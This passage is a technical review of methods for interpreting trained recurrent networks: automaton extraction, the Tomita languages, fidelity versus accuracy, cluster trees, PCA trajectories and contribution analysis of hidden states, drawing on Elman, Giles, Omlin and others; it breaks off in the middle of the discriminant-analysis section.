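# Extracting finite-state automata and analyzing hidden states of trained recurrent networks

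## Recurrent networks, hidden states and finite automata

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and feeds the result of each step into the next. Its memory is a list of numbers called the hidden state. Training shapes these numbers, and nobody decides in advance what they represent. A finite automaton also reads one symbol at a time, but its memory is only which of a small number of states it is in, and the whole machine can be drawn on a page. Since the late 1980s, researchers have tried to extract such automata from trained networks. They group the hidden states, plot them, or divide the space they lie in into regions, then treat the groups or regions as the states of an automaton. Critics have replied that the resulting automaton may reflect the grouping more than the network.

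Forcada (2002), in *Neural Networks*, traces both automata theory and the study of artificial neural networks to a 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, which presented a logical model of idealized neurons that either fire or stay silent. Stephen Kleene and Marvin Minsky turned the model into a theory of finite automata, and Minsky wrote in 1967 that for every finite-state machine there is a neural net that can simulate it. Forcada distinguishes this result about what a network can compute from what a network can learn to compute, since training may fail to find suitable weights even when they exist. Extraction starts with a trained network and is used to determine what that network computes.

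### Two recurrent networks

The simple recurrent network comes from Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*. In symbols:

h(t) = σ( W x(t) + U h(t−1) + b )

y(t) = σ( V h(t) + c )

Here x(t) is a vector that encodes the symbol at step t, h(t) is the vector of hidden-unit activations, and y(t) is the output. W, U and V are tables of weights, b and c are offsets, and training adjusts all five. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Elman implemented the feedback with extra "context units". After each step, the network copies its hidden activations into these units over connections fixed at 1.0, and at the next step the units act as a second input. He set the context units to 0.5 at the start of a sequence.

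A second-order network multiplies where Elman's network adds:

hᵢ(t) = σ( Σⱼ Σₖ Wᵢⱼₖ hⱼ(t−1) xₖ(t) )

In a second-order recurrent network, each weight multiplies the product of one old hidden activation and one input unit. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, gave the network one input unit per symbol of the alphabet, so that at each step one input is 1 and the others are 0. The terms for all other symbols are then zero, and when the network reads the symbol a, the update becomes h(t) = σ( W⁽ᵃ⁾ h(t−1) ). Each symbol therefore has its own table of weights, which the network applies to the hidden state. In the simple recurrent network, the symbol only adds a vector to the sum, and the table U is the same for every symbol.

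With N hidden units and L symbols, a second-order network has N²L recurrent and input weights, while a first-order network has N² + NL. The extra weights seem to help with training. In *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Giles, Miller and colleagues report that both kinds led to the same automata in preliminary tests, but first-order networks converged less often and more slowly.

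Researchers have trained such networks on two tasks. Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989), in *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained the network to predict the next symbol at every step. Omlin and Giles trained the network to classify each string, only at its end, by whether it belongs to a given set. One hidden unit also serves as the output, and a value above 0.5 means the network accepts the string.

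### What a hidden state holds

In a network with N hidden units, every hidden state is a point in the cube [0,1]ᴺ, called the state space. This point is the network's only record of the symbols so far, so if two different prefixes led to exactly the same point, the network would respond identically to any symbols that followed.

The hidden state need not record the prefix literally. Elman trained a network with two hidden units on a stream of bits in which every third bit was the exclusive-or of the two before it (1 if they differ, 0 if they match). After training, one unit was highly active when the recent bits were all alike and the other when they alternated, which is the distinction the prediction depends on. Neither unit stored the previous bit.

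With two units and a known task, an observer can work this out from the activations, but the weights help much less. Each new activation depends on all the old ones through a nonlinear function, which the network applies thirty times to process a string of thirty symbols, so the effect of one weight depends on the network's current activations. The labels of the units are also arbitrary, so shuffling them and rearranging the weights to match changes the weight table but not what the network computes. Hidden layers also typically spread information over many units and over a continuous range of values, which Das and Mozer identify as a further obstacle in *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction*.

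Small networks can have this problem too. In *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, Watrous and Kuhn trained networks with three state units and 32 weights to accept strings made only of 1s. Two of the networks made no mistakes on strings of up to 15 symbols. Watrous and Kuhn found a difference between them by running both on a string of one hundred 1s. One held its output steady. In the other, the hidden units began to oscillate after about the thirtieth symbol and the output dropped to near zero, so the network wrongly rejected the string.

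### Finite automata and when two states are the same

A deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, is a 5-tuple M = (Σ, Q, s₀, F, δ):

- Σ is the alphabet, a finite set of symbols.
- Q is a finite set of states.
- s₀ is the start state, a member of Q.
- F is the set of accepting states, a subset of Q.
- δ is the transition function from Q × Σ to Q, so the current state and the next symbol fix the next state.

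The machine M starts in s₀, applies δ once for each symbol, and accepts the string if its final state is in F. The strings that M accepts form its language, L(M), and a language is regular if some DFA accepts exactly the strings in it. The language of strings with some number of 0s followed by equally many 1s is not regular, because a DFA would need a separate state for each possible number of 0s.

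Any finite set of strings is regular, because a DFA can keep one state for each prefix. Every finite record of a network's answers therefore has some DFA that fits it, so a fit is weak evidence about the network unless the DFA is small or also matches the network's answers on strings outside the record.

The running example is the set of strings over 0 and 1 that do not contain 000. Its automaton has four states, A, B, C and D. Once 000 has occurred, the machine is in D and stays there. Before that, it is in A when the string so far is empty or ends in 1, in B when it ends in exactly one 0, and in C when it ends in exactly two. A is the start state, and A, B and C accept. Reading 0 moves the machine from A to B, from B to C and from C to D. Reading 1 in A, B or C takes it to A.

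On 0100, the machine goes from A to B, back to A, then to B and C, and accepts. On 1000, it stays in A for the first symbol, then passes through B and C to D, and rejects. Both strings have three 0s and one 1, so counting symbols would not distinguish them.

Two states are equivalent when they give the same outputs for all future inputs, regardless of how the machine reached them. Let δ*(s, w) be the state that the machine reaches from s after the string w. Then s and t are equivalent if, for every w including the empty string, δ*(s, w) and δ*(t, w) are both accepting or both rejecting. In the example, A, B and C all accept, but no two of them are equivalent, because the continuation 0 leads to rejection from C but not from A or B, and 00 leads to rejection from B but not from A. If the machine had a separate start state for the empty string, that state would behave like A under every continuation,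 and the two could be merged.

Minimization merges all equivalent states of a DFA. It first removes any state that no string reaches, then puts the accepting states in one group and the rejecting states in another. Whenever two states in a group move to different groups on the same symbol, it splits the group, and it stops when no group needs splitting. The final groups are the states of the smallest DFA for the language, which is unique apart from the names of its states.

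The definition of equivalence also applies to a network that accepts or rejects strings. The network has a starting point, a map from points to points for each symbol, and a region of the cube where it accepts, so it is an automaton with infinitely many states. Two hidden states are equivalent if no continuation ever makes the network's answers differ. Equivalent states can be far apart, and nearby states can lead to different answers many symbols later. For a DFA with n states (two or more), continuations of at most n − 2 symbols are enough to expose any difference. A network has no such bound, so testing a finite number of continuations can prove that two hidden states are different but cannot, by itself, prove that they are equivalent.

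### The Tomita languages

Most early extraction experiments used seven small languages from *Dynamic Construction of Finite Automata from Examples Using Hill-Climbing* (Tomita, 1982). Tomita's program, which used no neural network, started from an automaton and changed it step by step until it accepted all the positive sample strings and none of the negative ones. In the table, a star means zero or more repetitions.

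| Language | Strings that belong to it | States in the minimal DFA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `1*` | 2 |
| 2 | `(10)*` | 3 |
| 3 | no odd run of 1s directly followed by an odd run of 0s | 5 |
| 4 | no `000` | 4 |
| 5 | an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 |
| 6 | number of 1s minus number of 0s is a multiple of 3 | 3 |
| 7 | `0*1*0*1*` | 5 |

The state counts include a dead state such as D wherever the language needs one.

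Papers define the fifth language differently. This report uses the version in the table, as do Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*. Watrous and Kuhn describe it as strings of bit pairs in which the total number of 01 and 10 pairs is even. This is equivalent, since they count 683 member strings of length 10 or less, exactly the number with even numbers of 0s and 1s. Das and Mozer print the expression `[(01|10)(01|10)]*`, which excludes 00 and 11 and so defines a different language, whose minimal automaton has seven states.

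The definition of the third language also varies. Watrous and Kuhn forbid an odd run of 0s anywhere after an odd run of 1s, while Das and Mozer forbid it only directly after. The string 100110, for example, is allowed only under Das and Mozer's rule. Both versions need five states, so an extracted machine with the right number of states does not show which version the network learned.

### Fidelity and accuracy

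Accuracy is how often a network, or the machine extracted from it, gives the correct answer for the target language. Fidelity is how often the machine gives the same answer as the network, right or wrong.

Suppose a network trained on the "no 000" language classifies 15 of the 16 strings of length four correctly but wrongly accepts 1000, and the extraction method returns the four-state automaton above. The automaton classifies all 16 strings correctly, so its accuracy is 100 per cent. Its fidelity is 15 out of 16, about 94 per cent, because it rejects 1000 and the network does not. An automaton that differed only in accepting 1000 would have perfect fidelity but lower accuracy. It would be the better choice for predicting what this network will do, although the four-state automaton is better for describing the language.

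Watrous and Kuhn found nearly this case. One of their networks for language 4 wrongly accepted 000 and 1000, gave an undecided output on 0100, and made no other error on strings of up to 15 symbols. Giles and colleagues trained networks on a randomly generated ten-state language and tested them on all 65,535 strings of length 15 or less. The networks made errors, usually on less than 1 per cent of the strings, while the correct extracted automaton made none. Giles and colleagues report that the automaton outperformed its network. It does recognize the language better, but it describes the network inaccurately because it reproduces none of the network's errors.

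On a yes-or-no task, the machine and the network disagree on exactly those strings where one is right and the other is wrong. If the machine is perfect, its fidelity equals the network's accuracy. If each errs on 10 per cent of the strings, they may disagree on anywhere from 0 to 20 per cent, depending on how much their errors overlap.

Accuracy and fidelity also depend on the test strings. Of the 2,047 strings with at most ten symbols, only 11 belong to language 1, so a machine that rejects every string is 99.5 per cent accurate. Its fidelity to any network that had learned the language would be about as high.

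### Why researchers wanted automata

Around 1990, the most obvious motive for extracting automata was to find out what a network had learned. Omlin and Giles wrote that not understanding the rules behind networks' performance had limited their use in some applications. Regular languages were a convenient place to start because the right answer is known and a network must retain state information indefinitely to reach it. Omlin and Giles did not claim that recurrent networks were the best tools for learning such languages.

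An extracted automaton can also be used to predict how the network will treat untested strings, since a test set is finite but a DFA gives an answer for strings of every length. Those answers may not match the network's behavior. Watrous and Kuhn extracted a correct automaton for language 1 from the network that began to oscillate on one hundred 1s. The automaton accepts that string, which is correct for the language but does not predict what the network does.

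Researchers also hoped to transfer knowledge between networks and symbolic programs, which store it as explicit rules. Giles and colleagues pointed out that an extracted automaton can be used without the network. Omlin and Giles also transferred knowledge in the opposite direction, using a partly known automaton to set some of a second-order network's weights before training. They reported that training then took significantly less time. They proposed repeating a cycle of inserting rules, training the network and extracting rules, with the current automaton determining the network's size.

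## 1987 to 1991: grouping hidden states by cluster analysis

A network's weights are hard to interpret, but its hidden activations are easy to record and compare. Between 1987 and 1991, several researchers grouped these activations with hierarchical cluster analysis, a standard statistical method that arranges points in a tree by distance. The method does not use categories such as "noun" or "vowel", so when its groups match them, the network may have learned those categories, but the match can also have other causes.

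### Building a tree

The analyst first fixes the weights, runs a set of inputs through the network and records the hidden vector after each one. If an input occurs in many contexts, the analyst can average its vectors into one. The next step is to compute the distance between every two vectors, usually the Euclidean distance:

d(u, v) = √( Σᵢ (uᵢ − vᵢ)² )

Agglomerative clustering then puts each vector in its own group, merges the two nearest groups, computes the distance from the new group to each of the others, and repeats until one group is left. The merges form a tree in which each vector is a leaf and two branches join at the distance at which their groups merged.

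Suppose a network with two hidden units has these average vectors for four words: boy (0.9, 0.2), girl (0.8, 0.3), see (0.2, 0.8) and chase (0.1, 0.9). Boy and girl differ by 0.1 on each unit, so their distance is √0.02, or about 0.14, and the same holds for see and chase. These two pairs merge first. To merge the pairs with each other, the analyst needs a rule for the distance between groups, called the linkage. The four distances between a noun and a verb are 0.78, 0.92, 0.92 and 1.06. Average linkage uses their mean, 0.92, while single linkage uses the smallest and complete linkage uses the largest. All three rules give the same tree here, with the nouns on one branch and the verbs on the other. The wide gap between 0.14 and 0.92 suggests that the two groups are separate.

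The rules can disagree when the points are spread more evenly. For example, a single hidden unit might have activations of 0, 0.30, 0.62 and 0.96 for four inputs. Every rule merges 0 and 0.30 first. Under single linkage, 0.62 joins that pair next, because it is 0.32 away from 0.30 and 0.34 away from 0.96, and 0.96 joins last. Complete linkage measures the distance from 0.62 to the farther member of the pair, 0, which is 0.62, so it merges 0.62 with 0.96 instead and the tree has two pairs. This second tree seems to show two categories, although the activations are almost evenly spaced and give hardly any evidence for them.

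The clusters also depend on how distance is measured. Among the vectors (0.2, 0.1), (0.8, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.2), the first and third are closest by Euclidean distance. If the analyst measures the angle between vectors instead, the first and second merge immediately because they point in the same direction.

### Trees of averages

Thornton (1994), in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*, traces the method's popularity to NETtalk, a network that converts English spelling into speech sounds. NETtalk is feedforward, so it carries nothing over from one step to the next and has no hidden state in the sense used for recurrent networks. Its 203 input units encode a window of seven letters, its hidden layer has 80 units, and its 26 output units encode the sound of the middle letter. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, trained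 it to 95 per cent accuracy on the 1,000 most common English words. They then averaged the hidden vectors for each letter-sound pair and clustered the 79 averages by Euclidean distance with complete linkage.

Vowels and consonants separated completely. The vowels then divided by letter, while the consonants grouped more by similarity of sound. Thornton stresses that the network learned these distinctions from the data, but the output code supplied part of them. Sejnowski and Rosenberg had chosen output units that describe vowels by height (high, medium or low) and most consonants by how the mouth produces them (stop, nasal, fricative and so on). The code for stress also treated vowels differently from other letters. A hidden layer that must produce similar outputs for all vowels is likely to have similar activations for them. The grouping of vowels by letter is more informative, because the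 output code describes only sounds.

Elman gave his word-prediction network no such help. It had 31 input units, 150 hidden units and 31 output units. Each of the 29 words had its own input unit, so the input codes for any two words were equally different. A program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", and Elman joined them into one stream without breaks. The network processed the stream six times, predicting the next word at each step. Because the next word could rarely be predicted with certainty, Elman compared the outputs with the actual frequencies of the possible next words. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors averaged 0.916, where 1 would mean that the proportions matched exactly.

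Elman then froze the weights, recorded a hidden vector for each of the roughly 27,000 words in the stream, and averaged the vectors for each distinct word. Hierarchical clustering of the 29 averages produced a tree with the 11 verbs on one main branch and the 18 nouns on the other. The verbs divided according to whether they always, sometimes or never took an object. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, the animates into humans and animals, and the animals into large and small.

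Averaging made the tree small enough to draw, but it may also have created some of its structure. Tony Plate pointed this out to Elman, who reports the warning in a footnote. The reason is visible in the equation for the simple recurrent network. Averaged over all the places where a word w occurs, the input to the hidden layer, before the sigmoid, is

W x_w + U h̄_w + b

where x_w is the input vector for w and h̄_w is the average hidden state just before w. Much the same words precede boy and girl, so h̄_w is nearly the same for both, and it differs from the average for see. The shared term draws the vectors for boy and girl together even if W and U are random. A tree of averages could therefore separate nouns from verbs, at least partly, in a network that had learned nothing.

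Plate proposed clustering the individual occurrences. Elman did so, and reports that no occurrence of any word fell in another word's branch and that the tree was otherwise the same. This shows that the averages did not misrepresent the individual vectors, but much of the worry remains. All occurrences of "boy" share the term W x_w, so they would tend to lie close together even without training, and each hidden state still depends on the preceding words. A more direct control would be a tree from the same network before training, which Elman does not report. Others later found clusters in untrained networks.

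The tree of individual occurrences also showed structure that was missing from the 29-leaf tree of averages. With some exceptions, occurrences of *boy* at the start of a sentence grouped together, and so did those at the end, which divided further by the words that came before. Occurrences of *girl* were arranged the same way. This information about position and history is what a recurrent network adds to a lookup table of words.

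Elman next replaced man with a new word, zog, wherever man could occur, and ran 10,000 new sentences through the frozen network. The average vector for zog took man's place in the tree. Elman compares this to a person guessing a new word's meaning from its context. The result also fits Plate's point. Zog probably used one of the two spare input units that Elman had set aside. If so, its input weights were still at their random starting values, and only the preceding words could have placed it among the words for humans.

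Chater and Conkey (1992), in *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment with 150 hidden units and got a worse tree. It separated nouns from verbs poorly, although their network also predicted less accurately than Elman's. When they averaged the same hidden states by the word to be predicted, instead of the word just read, nouns and verbs separated well. Averaging the change in the hidden state that each word caused worked about equally well. How clearly the network appeared to distinguish nouns from verbs therefore depended on what they averaged.

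### Trees of single hidden states

A small grammar allows a stricter test, because its states are known. In *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, Cleeremans and his co-authors used a grammar that the psychologist Arthur Reber devised for experiments on human learning. To generate a string, one follows the arrows from node 0 to node 5, writing down a letter at each step.

| Node | Letters that can come next, and where they lead |
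|---|---|
| 0 | T to 1, P to 2 |
| 1 | S to 1, X to 3 |
| 2 | T to 2, V to 4 |
| 3 | X to 2, S to 5 |
| 4 | P to 3, V to 5 |
| 5 | end of string |

The network had three hidden units and learned from 60,000 strings to predict the next letter. It counted as accepting a string if the activation for each letter that came next, and for the end symbol, was above 0.3. Of 70,000 random strings, it accepted all the grammatical ones (0.3 per cent) and no others.

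The hidden states grouped by node, whichever letter the network had just read. The group for node 5, for example, contained states that followed a V and states that followed an S. The grouping also separated nodes 1 and 3, even though both allow X or S next and a network could predict correctly at either node with the same hidden state. The nodes differ in what follows an X. An X from node 1 leads to another choice between X and S, while an X from node 3 leads to a choice between T and V. In *Graded State Machines*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991) report that some networks with three hidden units developed almost identical states for the two nodes, and that these networks could not distinguish the first X in a string from the second. This failure is good evidence that the separation matters.

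Within each node's group, the hidden states divided again by the path that led there. At node 5, strings ending in VV, PS and SXS formed separate subgroups. Each of these strings can be followed only by the end of the string, so separating them does not improve the network's predictions. Servan-Schreiber and his co-authors had found some information about the path in untrained networks, so they attribute the division to the recurrent connections themselves.

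Servan-Schreiber and his co-authors drew two transition diagrams for the network. In the first, the prefixes T, TS and TSS all lead to a single state 1, as in the grammar. In the second, which they call more accurate, the prefixes lead to three slightly different states, 1, 1′ and 1″, and an X leads from these to 3, 3′ and 3″. Minimization would merge the three versions of each state because they allow the same continuations. The first diagram is a fair description of what the network accepts, and the second is closer to its hidden states. An analyst can get either diagram from the same cluster tree by choosing the height at which to cut it. They called the network a "graded state machine" because its states can be more or less alike, while those of an ordinary automaton are only the same or different.

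The grouping by node also depended on the network's size. With 15 hidden units, the network learned the same grammar from fewer training strings and still accepted all the grammatical strings and no others, but only nodes 4 and 5 had a single group each. The groups for nodes 1, 2 and 3 split according to the letter that led to the node. Node 4 could not have split this way, because only a V leads to it. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues call the close match in the three-unit network the exception. They suggest that a network with so few units has no room for redundant versions of a node.

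The extra information about the path is sometimes useful. In another experiment, they trained a 15-unit network on 21 of the 43 grammatical strings with three to eight letters. Either P or V can follow TSSXXV, but only V can follow TSSSXXV, because a string that continued with P would exceed eight letters. The network learned this difference, which depends on a single S five letters back. In the same network's tree, the states after the final V of a string also divided by path, but this division had no effect because the network always predicted the end with maximum certainty. The two kinds of division look alike in a tree, and only the network's outputs show which one affects its predictions.

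### From the tree to the network

Clustering produces a tree from any set of vectors, even random numbers, so the evidence is the tree's match with outside labels. If we assigned Elman's 29 words at random to the leaves of his tree, the chance that the 11 verbs would exactly fill the smaller main branch is 1 in about 35 million, so chance is not a serious explanation. Averaging and the statistics of the text remain possible explanations, because either would reliably produce this match.

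Chater and Conkey tested the second of these. For each word in the training text, they computed the probabilities of the words that could follow it, then clustered these lists without using a network. The resulting tree was very similar to the one from their network's hidden states. They took this as a sign that the network had learned the relevant statistics. Thornton drew a harsher conclusion from this result and from work by Steven Finch and Chater, who had recovered grammatical categories by clustering words in a large body of messages from online discussion groups. He thought such analyses tell us mainly about the environment in which the network was trained, and little about the network.

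Thornton's objection is strong against the noun and verb groups. A network that predicts the next word well must somehow reflect the statistics of the text, so we learn little more from finding them in its hidden layer than from its prediction score. The objection is weaker against the Reber experiments. The networks with 3 and 15 hidden units learned the same grammar and accepted the same strings, but their trees differed. Neither the training data nor the behaviour can explain that difference, so the trees did reveal something about the networks.

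Even a real grouping may have no effect on what the network does next. Suppose four hidden states are (0.9, 0.50), (0.9, 0.54), (0.1, 0.50) and (0.1, 0.54), and the output is σ(100(h₂ − 0.52)), where h₂ is the second activation. The tree pairs the states that share their first activation, at a distance of 0.04, and joins the two pairs at about 0.80. But the output is 0.12 when the second activation is 0.50 and 0.88 when it is 0.54, whatever the first activation is. It therefore depends only on the differences within each pair, which are the smallest distances in the tree.

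Servan-Schreiber and colleagues found a case much like this in a trained network. Their strings began and ended with the same letter, T or P, with a stretch of Reber grammar in between. During training, some letters in the middle stretch were more frequent after one first letter than after the other. On test strings without that difference, a network with 15 hidden units predicted the last letter correctly every time. In their tree for this grammar, hidden states from the same point in the middle stretch lay close together whether the string had begun with T or P, and states from different points lay further apart. The small differences within each group held the information needed to predict the last letter. An automaton with one state per group would have lost that information and could not have predicted the letter.

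Defenders can reply that comparing trees from several networks gives better evidence than a single tree. Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained three versions of NETtalk from different random weights. The final weights were completely different, but the trees had the same hierarchies, with some differences in detail. Trees can be compared even though a unit in one network has no obvious counterpart in another, because reordering the hidden units doesn't change the distances used to build the trees. The agreement shows that the hierarchies were not an accident of one training run. It doesn't show how much of the structure comes from the network and how much from the data, since all three versions learned from the same words with the same output code.

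*Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* (Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, 1988) clustered hidden states at different points during training, which helps separate structure that training adds from structure that was there before. Their 1991 paper gives further evidence that training adds structure, using a measure that doesn't involve clustering. Before training, the overall frequency of each letter best explained the outputs of a 15-unit network. After 50 to 100 passes through the data, the probability of each letter given the one before it explained them best. As training continued, the best explanation used longer and longer stretches of preceding letters, up to five and eventually six.

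*Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) turned the comparison of distances into a general method for relating brain activity to computational models. The method compares the two tables of distances directly, without building a tree, so there is no linkage to choose. Researchers still have to choose a distance measure, and *Mind over metrics*, in The Transmitter, criticizes a literature full of competing measures of similarity. They also still disagree about what similarity shows about mechanism, and Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues attribute contradictory findings from this method to mistaken inferences from one to the other.

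A more direct test would be to move a hidden state from one group to another and see whether the output changes accordingly, but none of the early studies of NETtalk, word prediction or the Reber grammar did this. A cluster tree also lacks the transitions that an automaton needs. Its groups are candidates for the set of states Q, but to define the transition function δ, the analyst must also check that each symbol takes all members of a group to the same group. Elman acknowledged that clustering loses the order in which the hidden states occur, and proposed plotting their movement along a few main directions of variation.

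## 1989 to 1995: plotting hidden states along principal components

A cluster tree does not show the order in which hidden states occur, so Elman turned to principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method that finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. He used it on hidden states in a 1989 technical report and more fully in 1991. With PCA, he could plot a network's movement through 70 dimensions along just a few directions. Much of the criticism of the method concerns the fact that those directions are not necessarily the ones that most affect the network's output.

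### From hidden states to a path

As for a cluster tree, the analyst first records the hidden vector h(t) after each of T symbols. The analysis then goes as follows:

1. Subtract the mean hidden state h̄ from every vector, which gives z(t) = h(t) − h̄.
2. Form the covariance matrix C = (1/T) Σₜ z(t) z(t)ᵀ. Its entry for units i and j is positive if the two units tend to be high together and low together.
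3. Find the eigenvectors of C, which are the directions vₖ for which C vₖ = λₖ vₖ. They have length 1 and lie at right angles to each other. The eigenvalue λₖ is the variance of the hidden states along vₖ, and component 1 is the direction with the largest eigenvalue.
4. Project each hidden state onto the chosen directions: pₖ(t) = vₖ · z(t).
5. Plot the projections for one sequence and join them in order. The resulting path is called a trajectory.

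Suppose a network with two hidden units goes through the states (0.8, 0.8), (0.6, 0.4), (0.2, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6). The mean is (0.5, 0.5), each unit has a variance of 0.05, and their covariance is 0.04. Component 1 is the diagonal along which both units rise together, with an eigenvalue of 0.09, and component 2 is the other diagonal, with an eigenvalue of 0.01. Component 1 therefore carries 90 per cent of the variance. The projections are (0.42, 0), (0, 0.14), (−0.42, 0) and (0, −0.14), so the trajectory is a narrow loop. A cluster tree would merge the states from steps 2 and 4 first, because they are closest. The plot also shows that the network passes through them in opposite directions along component 1.

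In "boy sees boy", the two occurrences of *boy* appear as two points on the path, with different states before and after each. Elman came to think of words as cues that move the network from one state to another, the way the numbers in a combination move a lock.

If the analyst keeps all N components, PCA only rotates the axes and preserves every distance, but dropping components loses information. The sign of each component is arbitrary, so "left" and "up" have no meaning in these plots. When two eigenvalues are nearly equal, the directions of their components are unstable, because a slightly different sample of hidden states could rotate both components within the plane they span.

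### Elman's sentences with relative clauses

Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, trained a simple recurrent network to predict the next word in sentences from this grammar, where brackets mark an optional part:

- A sentence is a noun phrase, a verb phrase and a full stop.
- A noun phrase is a name (*John*, *Mary*), a noun, or a noun with a relative clause.
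- A verb phrase is a verb (with a noun phrase as its object).
- A relative clause is *who* with a noun phrase and a verb phrase, or *who* with a verb phrase.

The nouns were *boy*, *girl*, *cat*, *dog* and their plurals. Verbs had to agree with their subjects in number. *Chase* and *feed* required an object, *see* and *hear* could take one, and *walk* and *live* could not. Because a relative clause could contain another noun phrase, the grammar allowed sentences such as "boys who girls who dogs chase see hear", in which the verbs must match the nouns in reverse order. No finite automaton can accept exactly the sentences of this grammar, because the nesting has no limit.

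The main hidden layer had 70 units. As in Elman's earlier word-prediction network, each word had its own input unit. In pilot work, the network failed to learn when it received the full range of sentences from the start. Elman therefore trained it in four phases, each with five passes through 10,000 new sentences. The share of sentences with relative clauses rose from zero to 25, 50 and 75 per cent. On new sentences, the cosine between the outputs and the true probabilities of the next word averaged 0.852. After "boys who Mary chases", the network predicted another verb, although *chases* normally needs an object. It had apparently encoded *boys* as the object.

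Elman then computed the principal components and looked through the trajectories of a few test sentences for components that tracked the grammar.

| Component | What varied along it |
|---|---|
| 2 | whether the subject of the main clause was singular or plural |
| 1 and 3 together | the type of verb, and whether a noun was subject or object |
| 4 | nouns versus verbs |
| 1 and 11 together | how deeply a clause was embedded |

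For number agreement, he compared "boy who boys chase chases boy" with "boys who boys chase chase boy", neither of which had occurred in training. Along component 2, the two paths separated at the first noun, stayed apart through "who boys chase" and came together at the main verb, after which the subject's number no longer affects which words can follow. The gap alone is weak evidence that the network had learned to track number, because even an untrained recurrent network would carry some trace of the first word for a while. The timing is more convincing, because a fading trace would more likely have shrunk gradually. This gap lasted through three words that don't affect the agreement, then closed at the main verb, even though the two sentences have different verb forms there.

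To study embedded clauses, Elman used sentences such as "boy chases boy who chases boy". In the plane of components 1 and 11, the hidden state traced a characteristic shape as the main clause went from subject to verb to object. The relative clause repeated the shape a little to the left and slightly lower, close to the noun it modified. A further relative clause produced another displaced copy. The network therefore seemed to represent every clause with a similar trajectory and encode the clause's depth in the trajectory's position. This encoding degraded after about three levels. The degradation mattered most when one clause interrupted another, because the network then had to return to an earlier subject. When clauses followed one another, the network did not need the depth, but the copies were still displaced.

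Depth thus appeared partly on component 11, which had less variance than ten other directions. An analyst looking only at components 1 and 2 would have missed it. But seventy components form 2,415 pairs, and some of those planes would probably show a tidy pattern for four sentences by chance. Elman reports that the embedding pattern held for all sentences with the same grammatical form, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but he gives no count and no comparison with an untrained network.

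Elman also did not test whether the network uses these directions, for example by shifting the hidden state along component 2 just before the main verb and checking whether the prediction switched from *chases* to *chase*. He did acknowledge that the plots could give an incomplete picture of the computation, because PCA is linear and later layers may combine the components nonlinearly.

### When the largest component is irrelevant

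Like clustering, PCA uses only the hidden states and ignores the output weights. Suppose the centred hidden states fall equally often on the four points (1, 0.1), (1, −0.1), (−1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), and the output is σ(50h₂), where h₂ is the second coordinate. The coordinates have variances 1 and 0.01 and zero covariance, so component 1 is the first coordinate and has 99 per cent of the variance. But the output depends only on h₂, and is 0.993 when h₂ is 0.1 and 0.007 when it is −0.1. A plot of component 1 would show two tight groups, each with equal numbers of accepted and rejected strings, so it would contain no information about the output.

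Plotting the first two principal components can also misrepresent a trained network. Bullinaria's *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks* examined a feedforward network like NETtalk, with 300 hidden units, that pronounced all 2,998 of its training words correctly. The first two components separated vowels, consonants and silent letters. For individual words, however, the plot put *give* with words that have a long *i*, such as *gibe*, and misplaced words ending in *-ind*, although the network made no such mistakes. The two components held only 9.6 and 7.8 per cent of the variance, so a two-dimensional plot left out most of it. In a network with 30 hidden units, they held 29 per cent between them, and the plots were only slightly better.

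Such plots may therefore show the broad regularities in a network's behaviour and miss the exceptions. An explanation built from the leading components could fail on new data even if it fits the familiar cases.

### Weighting activations by their effect

Contribution analysis, which Dennis Sanger introduced in 1989, brings in the outgoing weights. The contribution of hidden unit i to output unit j at step t is

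cⱼᵢ(t) = Vⱼᵢ hᵢ(t)

where Vⱼᵢ is the weight from the hidden unit to the output unit. A very active unit contributes little if its outgoing weight is small. Bullinaria also multiplies each contribution by the sign of the output unit's total input, so that a positive value always means that the hidden unit pushed the output the way it went.

In the four-point example, the outgoing weights are 0 and 50. The first coordinate contributes 0 and the second contributes 5 or −5, so PCA on the contributions finds the direction that determines the output.

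With many output units, the contributions form a three-way table of output units, hidden units and input patterns. Sanger applied PCA to slices of this table for a small version of NETtalk. A slice for one output unit shows which hidden units act together to control it, and a slice for one hidden unit shows which outputs it affects. *Analyzing Cross-Connected Networks* (Shultz and Elman, 1993) extended the method to networks built by cascade-correlation, an algorithm that adds hidden units during training. Some connections in these networks skip a layer, so the hidden activations account for only part of the output.

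Bullinaria also plotted hidden states along the output weights. The projection onto one output unit's weights, adjusted for its threshold, is the total input to that unit, so it always puts hidden states in the same order as the unit's outputs. In these plots, the long and short *i* separated cleanly. *Pint* fell on the correct side but near the border, as expected for an exception.

Neither Sanger's network nor Bullinaria's was recurrent, and both methods have a drawback when applied to recurrent networks. The methods measure the effect on the present output, but a hidden state must also hold information for later. In Elman's sentences, the hidden state must store whether the main subject was *boy* or *boys* while the network reads "who boys chase", even though the subject's number does not affect which words can come next inside the clause. A direction that stored the number but had no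 weight to the output would have a contribution of zero until the recurrent connections moved the information elsewhere. An analyst who kept only the directions with large contributions would discard information the network needs.

### Discriminant analysis

Canonical discriminant analysis starts from groups that the analyst chooses, such as all hidden states that lead to the same output. It divides the covariance matrix S into variation within the groups, W, and variation between their means, B, so that S = W + B. It then looks for the direction v that maximizes

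(vᵀ B v) / (vᵀ S v)

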